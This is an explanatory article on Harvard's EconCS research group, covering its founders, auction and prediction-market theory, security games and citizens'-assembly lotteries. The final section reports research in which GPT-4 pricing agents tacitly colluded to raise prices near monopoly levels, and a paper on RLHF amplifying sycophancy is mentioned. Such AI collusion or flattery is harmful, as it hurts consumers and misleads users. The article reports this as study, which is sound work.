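# The Harvard EconCS group: its founding, its core faculty and its place in Harvard computer science

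## How David Parkes founded the group, and the research it began with

The EconCS group is a computer science research group in Harvard University's John A. Paulson School of Engineering and Applied Sciences (SEAS). It was founded by David Parkes, a computer scientist who joined the Harvard faculty in July 2001 and is now dean of the school. The name is short for economics and computer science, and researchers also use it for the field of economics and computation, which uses the tools of both disciplines to study markets, votes and other group decisions. Its subjects include auctions, voting rules and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a forecast of the event's probability.

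Waggoner (2014), in *EconCS*, a talk to Harvard summer students, defined the field as mostly "the algorithmic study of systems of goal-directed agents", together with the study of the algorithms that arise in such systems. Economics or computer science alone tends to miss half of the problem. An economist can write auction rules that make honest bidding the best strategy, but the rules may require a computation that no machine could finish. A computer scientist can write a fast algorithm for dividing up goods, but it relies on information from participants who may have good reason to lie. The Harvard EconCS Group describes its central challenge as resolving "conflicts between game-theoretic and computational constraints".

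Economists had worked on auction rules since the 1960s, and the internet made the same questions matter to computer scientists. An open network, unlike a single machine, serves many owners with different aims, and a protocol that assumes cooperation breaks down once somebody gains by not cooperating. File-sharing networks, where each user gains by downloading and has little reason to upload, were an early case, and Parkes was writing about self-interest in them by 2003. Commerce moved online in the same years. One of Waggoner's main examples is the auction of advertising space beside search results, which a search engine holds afresh for each search, far too often for a human auctioneer. The field's main conference was for years called the ACM Conference on Electronic Commerce, and it kept the same initials when it became the Conference on Economics and Computation.

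### Two airport slots

Parkes finished his doctoral thesis, *Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, at the University of Pennsylvania in 2001, with the computer scientist Lyle Ungar as his adviser. The thesis is in mechanism design, the study of how to choose the rules of an auction, vote or market so that self-interested participants produce a good outcome. It concerns combinatorial auctions, in which bidders can bid on packages of items as well as on single items. Airport slots are a standard example. A take-off slot may be useless to an airline without a matching landing slot, so if the slots are sold one at a time, the airline must bid timidly or risk winning only one of them. It can avoid that risk by bidding on the two slots as a package.

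Suppose an airport offers two slots, A and B, to three bidders. Bidder 1 wants only the pair and values it at 10. Bidder 2 values A at 7 and has no use for B. Bidder 3 values B at 6 and has no use for A. Each submits a sealed bid, and the auctioneer applies the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, named after the three economists who developed it.

The auctioneer starts by finding the allocation with the highest total value. Giving the pair to bidder 1 yields 10. Giving A to bidder 2 and B to bidder 3 yields 7 + 6 = 13, so bidders 2 and 3 win.

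Each winner then pays the value that the other bidders lose because of its presence. Without bidder 2, the others could have reached a total of 10, with the pair going to bidder 1. In the chosen allocation they get 6, all of it bidder 3's, so bidder 2 pays 10 − 6 = 4. By the same calculation, bidder 3 pays 10 − 7 = 3. In general, bidder *i* pays V(−*i*), the best total the others could have reached without *i*, minus the total value they get in the chosen allocation.

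Bidder 2 does best to bid truthfully because its own bid isn't used to calculate its price; the 10 and the 6 both come from other people's bids. Its bid decides only whether it wins, and it wins with anything above 4. Lowering the bid from 7 to 5 would save nothing, since the price would still be 4. Lowering it to 3 would lose it a slot worth 7 that it could have had for 4. Overbidding changes the outcome only for a bidder whose true value is below 4, who would then win and overpay.

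In general, bidder *i*'s gain equals its own value plus the others' values in the chosen allocation, minus V(−*i*), which *i*'s report cannot affect. The auctioneer maximises the sum of the first two terms, using the value *i* reported, so when *i* reports truthfully, the auctioneer maximises *i*'s gain. These rules are strategyproof, meaning that no participant can gain by misreporting what they want. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, credit William Vickrey with the underlying discovery in 1961 and add that economists largely ignored it for a decade.

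The outcome is worse for the seller, who collects 4 + 3 = 7 even though bidder 1 was willing to pay 10 for the same two slots. Bidders 2 and 3 together outbid bidder 1 by 3, but neither could have done so alone. The rule therefore credits each of them with the whole margin and takes 3 off each bid, for a total discount of 6.

Revenue can fall to zero. If bidders 2 and 3 each bid 10, each pays 10 − 10 = 0. Even if they value the slots less, they can get this result by privately agreeing to overbid, because a strategyproof rule protects against one bidder lying alone but not against two colluding. *Ascending Proxy Auctions*, also by Ausubel and Milgrom, connects low or zero revenue under VCG with goods that are not substitutes, as is the case for bidder 1, who needs both slots or neither. The winners also pay less than the loser offered in an example from Parkes's 2001 paper *An Iterative Generalized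 Vickrey Auction*, where two winners pay 5 each and the losing bidder had offered 15. Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the sale. The slots go to the airlines that value them most, but someone still has to explain to bidder 1 why an offer of 10 lost to payments of 7.

### Asking bidders for less

Parkes focused on the number of packages bidders must value, rather than on revenue. Under VCG, every bidder must report a value for every package. Two slots make only three packages, but twenty make 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575. An airline that took one minute to value each would need almost two years. Even a minute is optimistic, because an airline must solve its own scheduling, marketing and revenue-management problems before it knows what a set of slots is worth, as Parkes (2006) observes in *Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, a survey chapter that reuses the thesis's title.

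The auctioneer also has a hard problem. Finding the best allocation is NP-hard, which means no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time, and VCG requires solving the problem once with all the bidders and once more without each winner in turn. The argument for bidding honestly depends on finding the true best allocation, so an approximate one can undermine it. Other researchers had begun to work on the auctioneer's problem, but Parkes thought they had neglected the bidders' side.

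Parkes's solution was to run the auction in rounds, as in the familiar English auction for a single item. If three bidders value a painting at 10, 8 and 6, the price climbs to just above 8 and stops. The winner never reveals the 10, and the third bidder may never bid. iBundle, the auction at the centre of the thesis, extends this approach to packages of items. In each round the auctioneer posts prices, and every bidder names the package it likes best at those prices. The auctioneer then works out which combination of bids brings in the most money and raises prices for the bidders who got nothing. A bidder needs to know only which package is its best buy at current prices, and it can often work that out from rough upper and lower bounds on its values.

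On the two airport slots, the prices of A and B rise in step with the price of the pair until bidder 1 gives up at 10, with bidders 2 and 3 bidding about 5 each. That settles who wins. It does not yet give the VCG payments of 4 and 3, so Parkes added a second phase, which looks to the bidders like more of the same auction. The auctioneer puts a dummy bidder in bidder 1's place and lets prices go on rising:

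- Bidder 3 drops out at 6, which is 1 more than its earlier bid. The auctioneer takes that 1 off bidder 2's bill: 5 − 1 = 4.
- A second dummy replaces bidder 3, and bidder 2 holds on until 7, which is 2 more than its earlier bid. The auctioneer takes that 2 off bidder 3's bill: 5 − 2 = 3.

Nobody pays the higher prices. The extra bidding serves only to measure how much each winner would have been willing to add.

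Early evidence suggests that all this saves less effort than one might hope. In one set of simulations, Parkes found, using his own measure, that bidders had revealed 77% of their value information by the end of the first phase and 83% by the end of the second. The price steps in those runs were small enough to get the allocation right 95% of the time, which took about 167 rounds on average.

The iterative auction also gives bidders a slightly weaker incentive to bid honestly. Honest bidding is a bidder's best strategy if the others are honest too, whereas under sealed-bid VCG it is best whatever the others do. Parkes proposed putting a software agent between each bidder and the auction to keep the bids consistent, but conceded that the incentive would still be slightly weaker than under sealed-bid VCG. In 2001 he had not proved that the second phase always reaches the VCG payments. He conjectured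 that it does, with proofs for special cases and experiments that supported the conjecture.

Parkes and his collaborators supplied some of the missing theory during his first years at Harvard. In 2002 Parkes and Ungar proved that the auctioneer can calculate the VCG payments from any prices that balance supply and demand both with all the bidders present and with each bidder removed in turn. In 2004 Parkes and Sébastien Lahaie, one of his first Harvard doctoral students, proved the converse: any auction that reaches the VCG outcome must also find such prices, whether or not it posts them. This result makes price-based auctions look like the natural design, but it also means that in the worst case no design, iterative or otherwise, can save bidders much work. The case for iterative auctions therefore depends on typical cases being easier than the worst one. Lahaie kept studying how to elicit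 bidders' values, the subject of his 2007 thesis, *A Modular Framework for Multi-Agent Preference Elicitation*.

### From one appointment to a group

Harvard SEAS's *David C. Parkes receives John McCarthy Award* and Harvard FAS's *David Parkes* both credit Parkes with founding the EconCS group, but neither gives a year. His résumé (Parkes, 2026) lists his Harvard courses, grants and students with their dates, which narrow down the founding date fairly well.

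The group cannot have begun before July 2001, when Parkes started as an assistant professor. Two of the doctoral students on his list, Chaki Ng and Adam Juda, have start dates in September 2001, and six more, including Lahaie, in September 2002. By 2003 he was publishing with several of them. In 2005 he and eight co-authors, four of them doctoral students he was then advising, presented a bidding language for combinatorial exchanges, which are markets where many buyers and sellers trade packages. A group of several people working on related problems therefore probably existed by the autumn of 2002 or soon after. His résumé doesn't show when it took the name EconCS. There may never have been a specific founding date, since research groups tend to form around a new professor without a formal start.

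Teaching probably helped the group form. In spring 2002 Parkes started a graduate course, CS 286r, "Topics at the Interface between CS and Economics", and 29 students enrolled. The topic changed from year to year, beginning with computational mechanism design, to which he returned in 2005 and 2007. Electronic market design drew 32 students in 2003, and iterative combinatorial exchanges drew 24 in 2004. The 2006 topic was learning in multi-agent systems, settings where several programs or people act at once, each with its own information and aims. The nine-author paper on iterative combinatorial exchanges came out in 2005, a year after the course covered them. The course therefore seems to have also been a place to start research, though the titles and dates alone can't prove that.

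Parkes's early grants were small. IBM gave $40,000 for work on auctions in which price is only one of several terms, and another $40,000 a year later for work on decentralised allocation in computer systems. NASA's Ames research centre gave $40,000 for a project on collective intelligence. In 2003 the National Science Foundation gave Parkes a Career award, its grant for promising junior faculty, worth $599,000 over five years. The award's title, "Mechanism Design for Resource Bounded Agents", nearly restates the problem of his thesis, which was how to design an auction for bidders who cannot think about everything.

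In 2004 the Federal Aviation Administration gave Parkes a $120,000 contract to study slot auctions for US airports. A visiting doctoral student from George Mason University spent that summer working on slots at LaGuardia in New York, and Pavithra Harsha, a doctoral student at MIT whom Parkes co-advised, wrote her thesis on market mechanisms for airport congestion.

Jason Woodard completed the group's first doctorate in May 2006. He had begun at Harvard a year before Parkes arrived and had a second adviser at the business school. Juda and Lahaie finished their doctorates in 2007, and four more students finished in May 2008. Parkes became an associate professor in July 2005 and received tenure in July 2008, as Gordon McKay Professor of Computer Science.

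### Where the research led

VCG maximises total value, but Parkes noted in 2006 that nobody knew of a general-purpose combinatorial auction that maximises the seller's revenue. He later applied machine learning to this problem, since a computer might be able to search for the best auction even if theorists could not derive it. In 2012 he and five co-authors won the best paper award at the field's main conference for a way of learning payment rules with statistical classifiers. From 2017 he worked with Paul Dütting, Zhe Feng and Harikrishna Narasimhan on neural networks that design the whole auction.

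RegretNet, the best-known result of that collaboration, is a neural network that takes in bids and outputs an allocation and a set of payments. Training on simulated bidders raises revenue and penalises regret, the amount a bidder could have gained by lying. The penalty brings regret close to zero without eliminating it, so RegretNet is only approximately strategyproof.

GemNet, which Tonghan Wang, Yanchen Jiang and Parkes published in 2024, is exactly strategyproof. Its network produces a menu of packages and prices for each bidder, using only the other bidders' bids, and the bidder gets whichever entry suits it best. As under VCG, lying cannot help, because a bidder's own bid does not change the prices it is offered. Bidder 2 in the airport example in effect had a menu too, with a choice between slot A for 4 and nothing. Two bidders may pick the same item from their separate menus, but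 GemNet's training discourages this and a final price adjustment rules it out. The Harvard EconCS Group reported that the 2024 Conference on Economics and Computation chose the GemNet paper as the exemplary paper of its AI track.

Two prizes in 2026 recognised different periods of this work. One was the John McCarthy Award for mid-career AI researchers, which Parkes received from the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Harvard SEAS reported that the citation praised his "pioneering algorithmic mechanisms that ensure efficiency, fairness, and incentive alignment", a description that covers most of his career.

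The other prize came from SIGecom, the field's professional society, which honours influential papers between ten and twenty-five years old (SIGecom, *Test of Time Award*). In *Parkes receives 2026 SIGecom Test of Time award*, Parkes (2026) names the winner as "Adaptive limited-supply online auctions", which he wrote with Mohammad Hajiaghayi and Robert Kleinberg in 2004. The award also honoured a related 2007 paper by Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and Tuomas Sandholm. In the auctions studied, buyers arrive over time and the seller has only a limited supply (University of Maryland, *Mohammad Hajiaghayi Earns ACM SIGecom Test of Time Honors*). "Online" means that the auctioneer must decide as bidders come and go.

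The problem resembles the secretary problem, in which an employer sees candidates one by one and the standard advice is to pass over the first batch, then hire the next candidate who is better than all of them. Bidders are harder to handle than candidates because they can lie about when they arrived as well as what they would pay. In the 2004 auction, the seller also observes first and sells afterwards, and the rules ensure that a bidder who is present for both periods gains nothing by pretending to have arrived late.

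## The computer scientists who joined: Yiling Chen, Ariel Procaccia and others

The EconCS group had one professor for its first seven years. Yiling Chen became the second in 2008, the year Parkes received tenure. She had studied economics in Beijing, earned a doctorate in information sciences at Penn State, and spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at Yahoo! Research. According to Penn State, she was promoted to associate professor in 2012 and received tenure in 2015.

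Chen worked on getting people to reveal what they know about the world, whereas Parkes's auctions get bidders to reveal what they want. Nobody can check whether an airline really values a slot at 7, but the truth about the world often comes out later. Anyone can check a forecast after the event, so an organiser can pay forecasters for accuracy. According to Harvard SEAS's *Computer Scientist Yiling Chen wins NSF CAREER Award* (2010), her grant for the foundations of prediction markets was $461,798.

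### The logarithmic market scoring rule

In a prediction market with few traders, someone with useful information may find nobody to take the other side of a bet. An automated market maker, a program that is always ready to buy or sell, solves this problem. But it needs a formula for setting prices, and whoever runs it will want to know how much it could lose.

The usual formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University devised. Suppose the question is whether a bridge will open this year. A "yes" share pays 1 if it does, and a "no" share pays 1 if it doesn't. The market maker keeps count of the shares it has sold of each kind, q₁ and q₂, and calculates

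C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)),

with one term for each possible outcome if there are more than two. The organiser chooses b in advance. A trader pays whatever the purchase adds to C.

If b = 100, C is 100 ln 2 = 69.3 before anyone trades, and each share costs 0.50. A trader then buys 50 "yes" shares. This raises C to 97.4, so the trader pays 28.1, or about 0.56 a share. The next "yes" share now costs e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 1) = 0.62, and the price of "no" has dropped to 0.38. The two prices always add up to 1, so they can be used directly as probabilities.

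A trader who thinks the bridge has a 62% chance of opening does best to buy until the price reaches 0.62, because shares cost less than their average worth of 0.62 before that point and more after it. If the bridge opens, the trader collects 50 and has gained 21.9, which equals 100 ln(0.6225/0.5). If it doesn't, the trader has lost 28.1, and 100 ln(0.3775/0.5) is −28.1. Buying shares at these prices is therefore equivalent to receiving a score for the change one made to the forecast. This argument assumes the trader considers only the current trade. A trader who plans to come back might push the price the wrong way, wait for others to follow, and then bet against them.

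The organiser's loss is limited. Each trader is scored on the change from the previous trader's forecast, so the intermediate forecasts cancel out and the organiser pays only for the improvement from the first forecast to the last. The most the organiser can lose here is 100 ln(1/0.5) = 69.3, when the last forecast is certain and correct. Traders who knew the bridge would open could buy 500 "yes" shares for 431.4 and collect 500, which would cost the organiser 68.6. Buying thousands more would add less than 1 to that loss. With N outcomes and equal starting prices, the limit is b ln N, however many people trade. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, accordingly describes group estimates as costing no more than individual ones.

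Choosing b is awkward because the organiser has to guess how much trading to expect before any takes place. At b = 1,000, the same 50 shares would move the price only to 0.51, which suits a busy market, but the organiser could lose 693. Researchers are still working on this problem, for instance in *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026).

### What Chen added to the theory

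Hanson's rule existed before Chen came to Harvard, and in 2007 she and David Pennock had already connected scoring rules with cost functions like C. In *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010), Chen and Vaughan made the connection exact for convex cost functions and found that machine learning researchers had been studying much the same thing under another name.

A program can combine predictions from several weather forecasters by giving each a weight and cutting the weights of those who do badly. In a standard method called Weighted Majority, a forecaster with total losses L gets a weight proportional to e^(−ηL), where η sets how quickly the weights change. In Hanson's market, an outcome with q shares sold gets a price proportional to e^(q/b). The two formulas are the same, with shares sold in place of negative losses and 1/b in place of η, so prices adjust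 more slowly when b is large.

More generally, Chen and Vaughan proved that every market with a convex cost function corresponds to an algorithm in a family called Follow the Regularized Leader. They also proved that a market with bounded loss yields a "no-regret" algorithm, meaning one whose average shortfall per round against the best single forecaster in hindsight shrinks towards zero.

This explanation of why prediction markets forecast well doesn't depend on the economists' strong assumptions about rational traders. It seems only partial, because the market learns from trades, and if all the traders are misinformed, its forecast will be wrong.

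Chen also worked on a problem much like the one Parkes had faced with packages. A market on the finishing order of ten horses has 3,628,800 outcomes, and with twenty horses no computer could add up the terms in C. *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* (2010), which Chen co-wrote, starts from the bets the organiser wants to offer, such as "horse 3 beats horse 5". The market maker sets prices by solving an optimisation problem over the combinations of payouts that could occur. When those combinations have a manageable mathematical description, the market maker doesn't need to list every order. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* still builds on this framework.

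Chen has recently worked on betting markets for questions that no event will settle. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, including Chen, 2026) considers which language model is better at some task. Traders can bet, submit test questions with answers, or do both. Once the market has gathered a set number of questions, the models' scores on them determine the result. Payments follow Hanson's rule, except that b falls as good evidence comes in.

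A trader who has bet on model A has a motive to hold back questions that A gets wrong. To weaken that motive, the market picks the winner at random, with each model's chance proportional to e^(score/τ). Suppose A answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, B answers 60, and τ is 0.1. A then wins with probability 73%. Replacing one question that only A got right with one that both got right lowers A's chance only to 71%, so a trader gains little by selecting evidence. But the model with the lower score wins more than a quarter of the time. A smaller τ would make that less likely, but it would also make selective evidence more valuable. It isn't obvious to what extent a market can both discourage selective evidence and reliably pick the model with the higher score.

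Chen remains Gordon McKay Professor of Computer Science. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Yiling Chen*, her current emphasis is on making AI systems hold up when people behave strategically towards them.

### Singer, Immorlica and Tambe

Yaron Singer came to Harvard in 2013 from a postdoctoral position at Google Research. According to Harvard SEAS's *Yaron Singer granted tenure*, he studied what algorithms can and cannot do when they learn their inputs from data, and machine learning that withstands deliberate interference. The first topic is relevant to the group's work on market design. Auction theorists usually assume that bidders report their values, but a company often has only estimates from past behaviour, and a method that works well on exact values may do badly on estimates.

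Harvard approved Yaron Singer's tenure in 2020, but by then he had co-founded Robust Intelligence, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses. Harvard SEAS's *Prof. Yaron Singer* lists his years on the faculty as 2013 to 2022. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in August 2024, and Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities* describes him as a former professor and a vice president at Cisco. He is the only one of the group's permanent computer science professors to have left.

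Nicole Immorlica of Microsoft Research held a visiting post. The EconCS Group's *People* page, from about 2020, lists her as a visiting assistant professor without a start date, and a later faculty list omits her.

Milind Tambe arrived from the University of Southern California in August 2019 as a full professor and director of Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society (CRCS). He was already well known for security games, which are models of how to guard many places with few guards. Suppose one team of rangers must protect two sites. A poacher would gain 3 at site A or 1 at site B if the site is unguarded, and nothing if it is guarded. If the rangers always guard A, the poacher goes to B and gains 1. If they choose a site by coin toss, the poacher goes to A and gains 1.5 on average. The rangers do best by choosing at random with a three-quarters chance of guarding A, which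 limits the poacher to an average of 0.75 at either site.

Harvard SEAS's *AI expert Milind Tambe joins Harvard University* reports that the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals Service have used this framework, and that a related system predicts poachers' behaviour for rangers. Tambe also brought projects on tuberculosis in India and on health care for homeless young people with HIV in Los Angeles. The difficulty in these projects is deciding whom to visit when there are too few health workers, and the participants often have no reason to lie. Public health thus became a large part of the group's research, which had started with auctions.

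An undated list by the EconCS Group names 31 doctoral students, not counting one repeated name. Tambe advised 11 of them, Parkes 12 (some jointly with others), Procaccia six and Chen two. Tambe was still director of CRCS in June 2026, and Harvard Kennedy School's *Milind Tambe* also lists him as director of "AI for Social Good" at Google Research India.

### Procaccia and the choice of citizens' panels by lottery

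Ariel Procaccia first joined the group as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, after a doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He worked with Chen, Parkes and the doctoral student John Lai on how to divide a cake so that everyone gets a fair share and nobody gains by lying about which parts they like. He left for Carnegie Mellon University in 2011. Harvard SEAS's *Computer scientist and applied physicist join SEAS* announced his return as a full professor in January 2020.

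Procaccia brought the group social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, along with a set of problems from politics. The best-known is how to pick a citizens' assembly, a panel of ordinary people who discuss a policy question and make recommendations. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, a few hundred volunteer, and the organisers choose the panel from the volunteers by lottery. Some groups, such as graduates, volunteer more often than others, so organisers set quotas to make the panel resemble the population.

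Suppose eight graduates and two non-graduates volunteer for a panel of four that must have two of each. Both non-graduates are certain of a seat. The graduates share the other two seats, so a fair lottery gives each of them a 1/4 chance. Without quotas, everyone's chance would be 4/10. The quotas make the gap between the two groups unavoidable, but an algorithm could add to the unfairness by picking the same two graduates every time, which would meet the quotas but leave the other six with no chance.

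Quotas on several features at once make it harder to see what is fair. A panel of two might need one woman and one man, and also one younger and one older person. Suppose the volunteers are three younger women, three older men, one younger man and one older woman. Nine valid pairs combine a younger woman with an older man, and one combines the younger man with the older woman. If all ten pairs are equally likely, the younger man and the older woman each have a 1/10 chance of being chosen, and everyone else has a 3/10 chance. If the organisers instead choose the younger man and the older woman a quarter of the time, and otherwise choose equally among the other nine pairs, everyone has a 1/4 chance.

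Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, including Procaccia, found a way to do this for real panels in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (*Nature*, 2021). Their algorithm, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance of selection as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. Because there are too many valid panels to list, the algorithm starts with a few and works out the fairest lottery over them. It then finds the panel that would improve the lottery most, adds it, and repeats. When no further panel would help, the lottery is provably as fair as any lottery over all the valid panels, and the algorithm draws a panel from it.

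The team compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, the method the UK's Sortition Foundation had been using, on data from ten real panels that six organisations had run in Europe and North America. LEGACY fills the panel one person at a time and tries to avoid breaking a quota later on. It pays no attention to anyone's overall chance. Four of the ten panels show the range:

| Organiser | Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
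|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (largest panel) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| of by for* | 321 | 30 | 9.3% | at most 0.03% | 4.7% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

LEGACY, the old method, did fairly well in the MASS LBP case, where the quotas were loose. In the other nine cases it left some volunteers with almost no chance of selection. In the median case, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN. LEXIMIN was bound to win on the lowest chance, since that is what it maximises, but it also did better on two general measures of inequality. A more serious limit is that LEXIMIN is fair only among volunteers, because people who ignore the invitation have no chance under either method.

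By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation alone had used LEXIMIN to select more than 40 panels. The researchers also set up Panelot, a free website where anyone can run LEXIMIN. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024) notes that it was used for Germany's citizens' assembly on nutrition.

Later work found that volunteers can raise their chances of selection by lying about themselves. In the graduate example, if one of the eight graduates claims not to be a graduate, the pool appears to contain seven graduates and three non-graduates, and the liar's chance rises from 1/4 to 2/3. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain that capping the highest chances limits the gain from lying, but the rule that does this most directly leaves many volunteers with no chance. They looked for a compromise that controls both the highest and lowest chances. Procaccia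 also worked with Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) on *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, which examines how to choose stand-ins for panel members who drop out.

*Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) questions the goal of equal chances. It proposes choosing uniformly among all the panels that meet the quotas, as if the organisers drew panels out of a hat until one qualified. People can understand that procedure, and it leaves the organisers no discretion over the odds. In the example with eight volunteers, though, this method gives the younger man and the older woman a 1/10 chance each.

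### Generative social choice

Voting theory normally starts with a fixed list of options. A citizens' panel, or a city that asks residents what to improve, has no such list, and people answer in their own words. *Generative Social Choice* (2023), by Sara Fish, Procaccia, Parkes and four co-authors, uses large language models to supply the missing options.

Suppose 100 residents write down their views and the city wants five statements that represent them, so each statement should represent 20 people. The language model drafts a statement that a group of 20 residents would all like as much as possible. The procedure assigns it to those 20, sets them aside, and repeats the process with the other 80. The model also predicts how much each resident would agree with each draft, since nobody could ask every resident about every draft. If the drafts and predictions are perfect, the procedure guarantees,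 for example, that if 20 residents would all rate an omitted statement 5 or higher on a scale of 1 to 6, at least one of them has been assigned a statement they rate 5 or higher. This prevents a majority from determining all five statements.

Real language models don't draft or predict perfectly. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) proved a weaker guarantee that holds despite moderate errors, and allowed for a limit on the total length of the statements. They also built a system, PROSE, and tested it on proposals for improving a city and on reviews of medicines. The proofs cover only what follows from the predictions, so someone still has to check the predictions against what residents actually think.

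The original paper appeared in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2026. That April, the Laude Institute gave a Harvard team that includes Procaccia a seed grant for work on civic discourse. Procaccia lists a 2026 paper with Tambe and Carter Blair under *Working Papers*, on representing texts by people's preferences instead of their meaning.

Much of his other recent work applies social choice to AI. Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and when the raters disagree, the company is in effect holding a vote. Procaccia's papers include *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which is about the tendency of models trained this way to flatter their users. He is now Alfred and Rebecca Lin Professor of Computer Science, a position that The Org's *Ariel Procaccia* dates to July 2025. The same profile lists him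 as a visiting researcher at Meta from February 2025, and Foresight Institute's *Ariel Procaccia* places that post in Meta Superintelligence Labs.

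## The economists around the group and the appointment of Yannai Gonczarowski

The professors who built the EconCS group all held posts in computer science, although half of its subject is economics. In the early years, the group had contact with economists mainly through doctoral students who had a second adviser at Harvard Business School and through lectures Parkes gave in other people's courses.

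The EconCS Group's list of former students includes five who finished between 2006 and 2009, each advised by Parkes and a business school professor. Parkes advised Jason Woodard with Carliss Baldwin, Adam Juda with Pai-Ling Yin, Jolie Martin with Michael Norton, and David Chen with Peter Coles. Katy Milkman's main adviser was Max Bazerman, and Parkes was her second. Norton and Bazerman study how people behave and make decisions, and are not economists.

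Woodard, Juda and Martin earned their doctorates in Information, Technology and Management, a programme that combined computing and business. Parkes sat on its degree committee from 2002 to 2009, and in 2007 he co-chaired the committee that planned the move to a successor programme, from which David Chen graduated. The group's list runs to 2019 but shows no business school adviser after 2009. Later co-advisers came from statistics and computer science, so the link with the business school probably depended on the joint programme.

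Parkes also presented his research to economics students. His résumé lists a guest lecture in Harvard's market design course in March 2003, on auctions in which it takes bidders effort to work out their own values. He spoke to the computational economics course in 2005 and returned to the market design course in 2006 to discuss the iterative combinatorial exchange. In 2017 and 2018 he spoke there on deep learning for economic design. From 2007 to 2018 he was also an editor of *Games and Economic Behavior*, an economics journal, where he handled computer science, auctions and mechanism design.

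None of this amounted to formal membership. The group's *People* page from about 2020 lists no economics professor and has no heading for affiliated faculty. An earlier page could have listed some, but the ties on record are between individuals.

### A post in two departments

Yannai Gonczarowski studied mathematics and computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where the game theorist Sergiu Hart and the computer scientist Noam Nisan advised his doctorate. After a short stay at Tel Aviv University, he became a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research New England, then joined Harvard as an assistant professor of economics and of computer science. Harvard University's *Yannai A. Gonczarowski* describes him as the first Harvard faculty member with appointments in both departments but does not give his start date. Harvard SEAS's *Yannai A. Gonczarowski* lists computer science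 as his primary teaching area and includes economics and computation among his research areas.

Gonczarowski calls his field "computer-science-inspired economics", meaning the use of computer science's methods and tastes to learn something that matters to economists. Parkes did roughly the reverse in his thesis, where he took a rule that economists already admired and tried to make it practical to compute. Gonczarowski has also done applied work, including the design of a national system that matches young Israelis to gap-year programmes.

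Gonczarowski teaches an undergraduate course listed as both Economics 1071 and CS 37. In his profile for Harvard's Lowell House, *Yannai Gonczarowski*, he explains that the course covers how incentives produce social phenomena that look strange from outside, and what policymakers and builders of online platforms should therefore keep in mind. Both departments also list his advanced doctoral course on computer-science-inspired economics.

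Other economists have worked with Gonczarowski without joining the group. In 2024 he and Scott Kominers, a business school professor whom Harvard University's *Faculty* lists as an affiliate of the economics department, organised a workshop on communicating clearly to market participants. Gonczarowski spent the 2025–26 academic year on leave at MIT, in its computer science laboratory and its business school. Harvard's pages still give his joint title but don't record whether he has returned.

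### Two sellers and a language model each

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing programs using Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error, can drift into high prices. Sceptics replied that Q-learning needs a long and costly training period and that a competitor can easily exploit it, so a real firm might never use it. Large language models come already trained, so Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put them into the same simulated market in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Sara Fish is a Harvard doctoral student who also worked with Procaccia on generative social choice, and Ran Shorrer is an economist at Penn State. The three thank Parkes for comments, along with the economists Shengwu Li of Harvard and Susan Athey, who had left Harvard for Stanford.

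Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. If they charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = 100 e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

units and earns (p₁ − 1) on each. The final 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm.

The competitive price is 1.47. When both firms charge it, neither can earn more in that period by changing its own price, and each sells about 47 units for a profit of 22.3. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. Each firm would then sell about 37 units and earn 33.75.

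Two separate firms have trouble staying at 1.92 because each gains by undercutting. If firm 1 drops its price to 1.65 while firm 2 stays at 1.92, the formula gives firm 1 a profit of about 41 and firm 2 less than 20. If firm 2 then retaliates and both end up at 1.47, firm 1 has gained about 7 once but loses more than 11 in every later period. A seller who cares about the future and expects retaliation will keep its price at 1.92, even if the two firms have never communicated.

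In the experiment, a separate language model set each firm's price for 300 periods. Every period, it received its production cost, a price ceiling, up to 100 periods of past prices, and its own sales and profits. It also received the plans and insights it had written the period before, since it had no other memory. Its prompt did not include the demand formula or the fact that its competitor was a computer, and the two models could communicate only through their prices.

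The researchers used GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that could reliably find the best price for a firm with no competitor. They gave it one of two sets of instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the model to explore. The first also told it not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The second suggested trying risky or aggressive options and said that pricing below the competitor usually means selling more.

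Prices rose above the competitive level under both sets of instructions. With the second set, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the first set, prices were clearly higher, and some runs went past 1.92, which is too high even for a monopolist. Total profits were close to the monopoly level.

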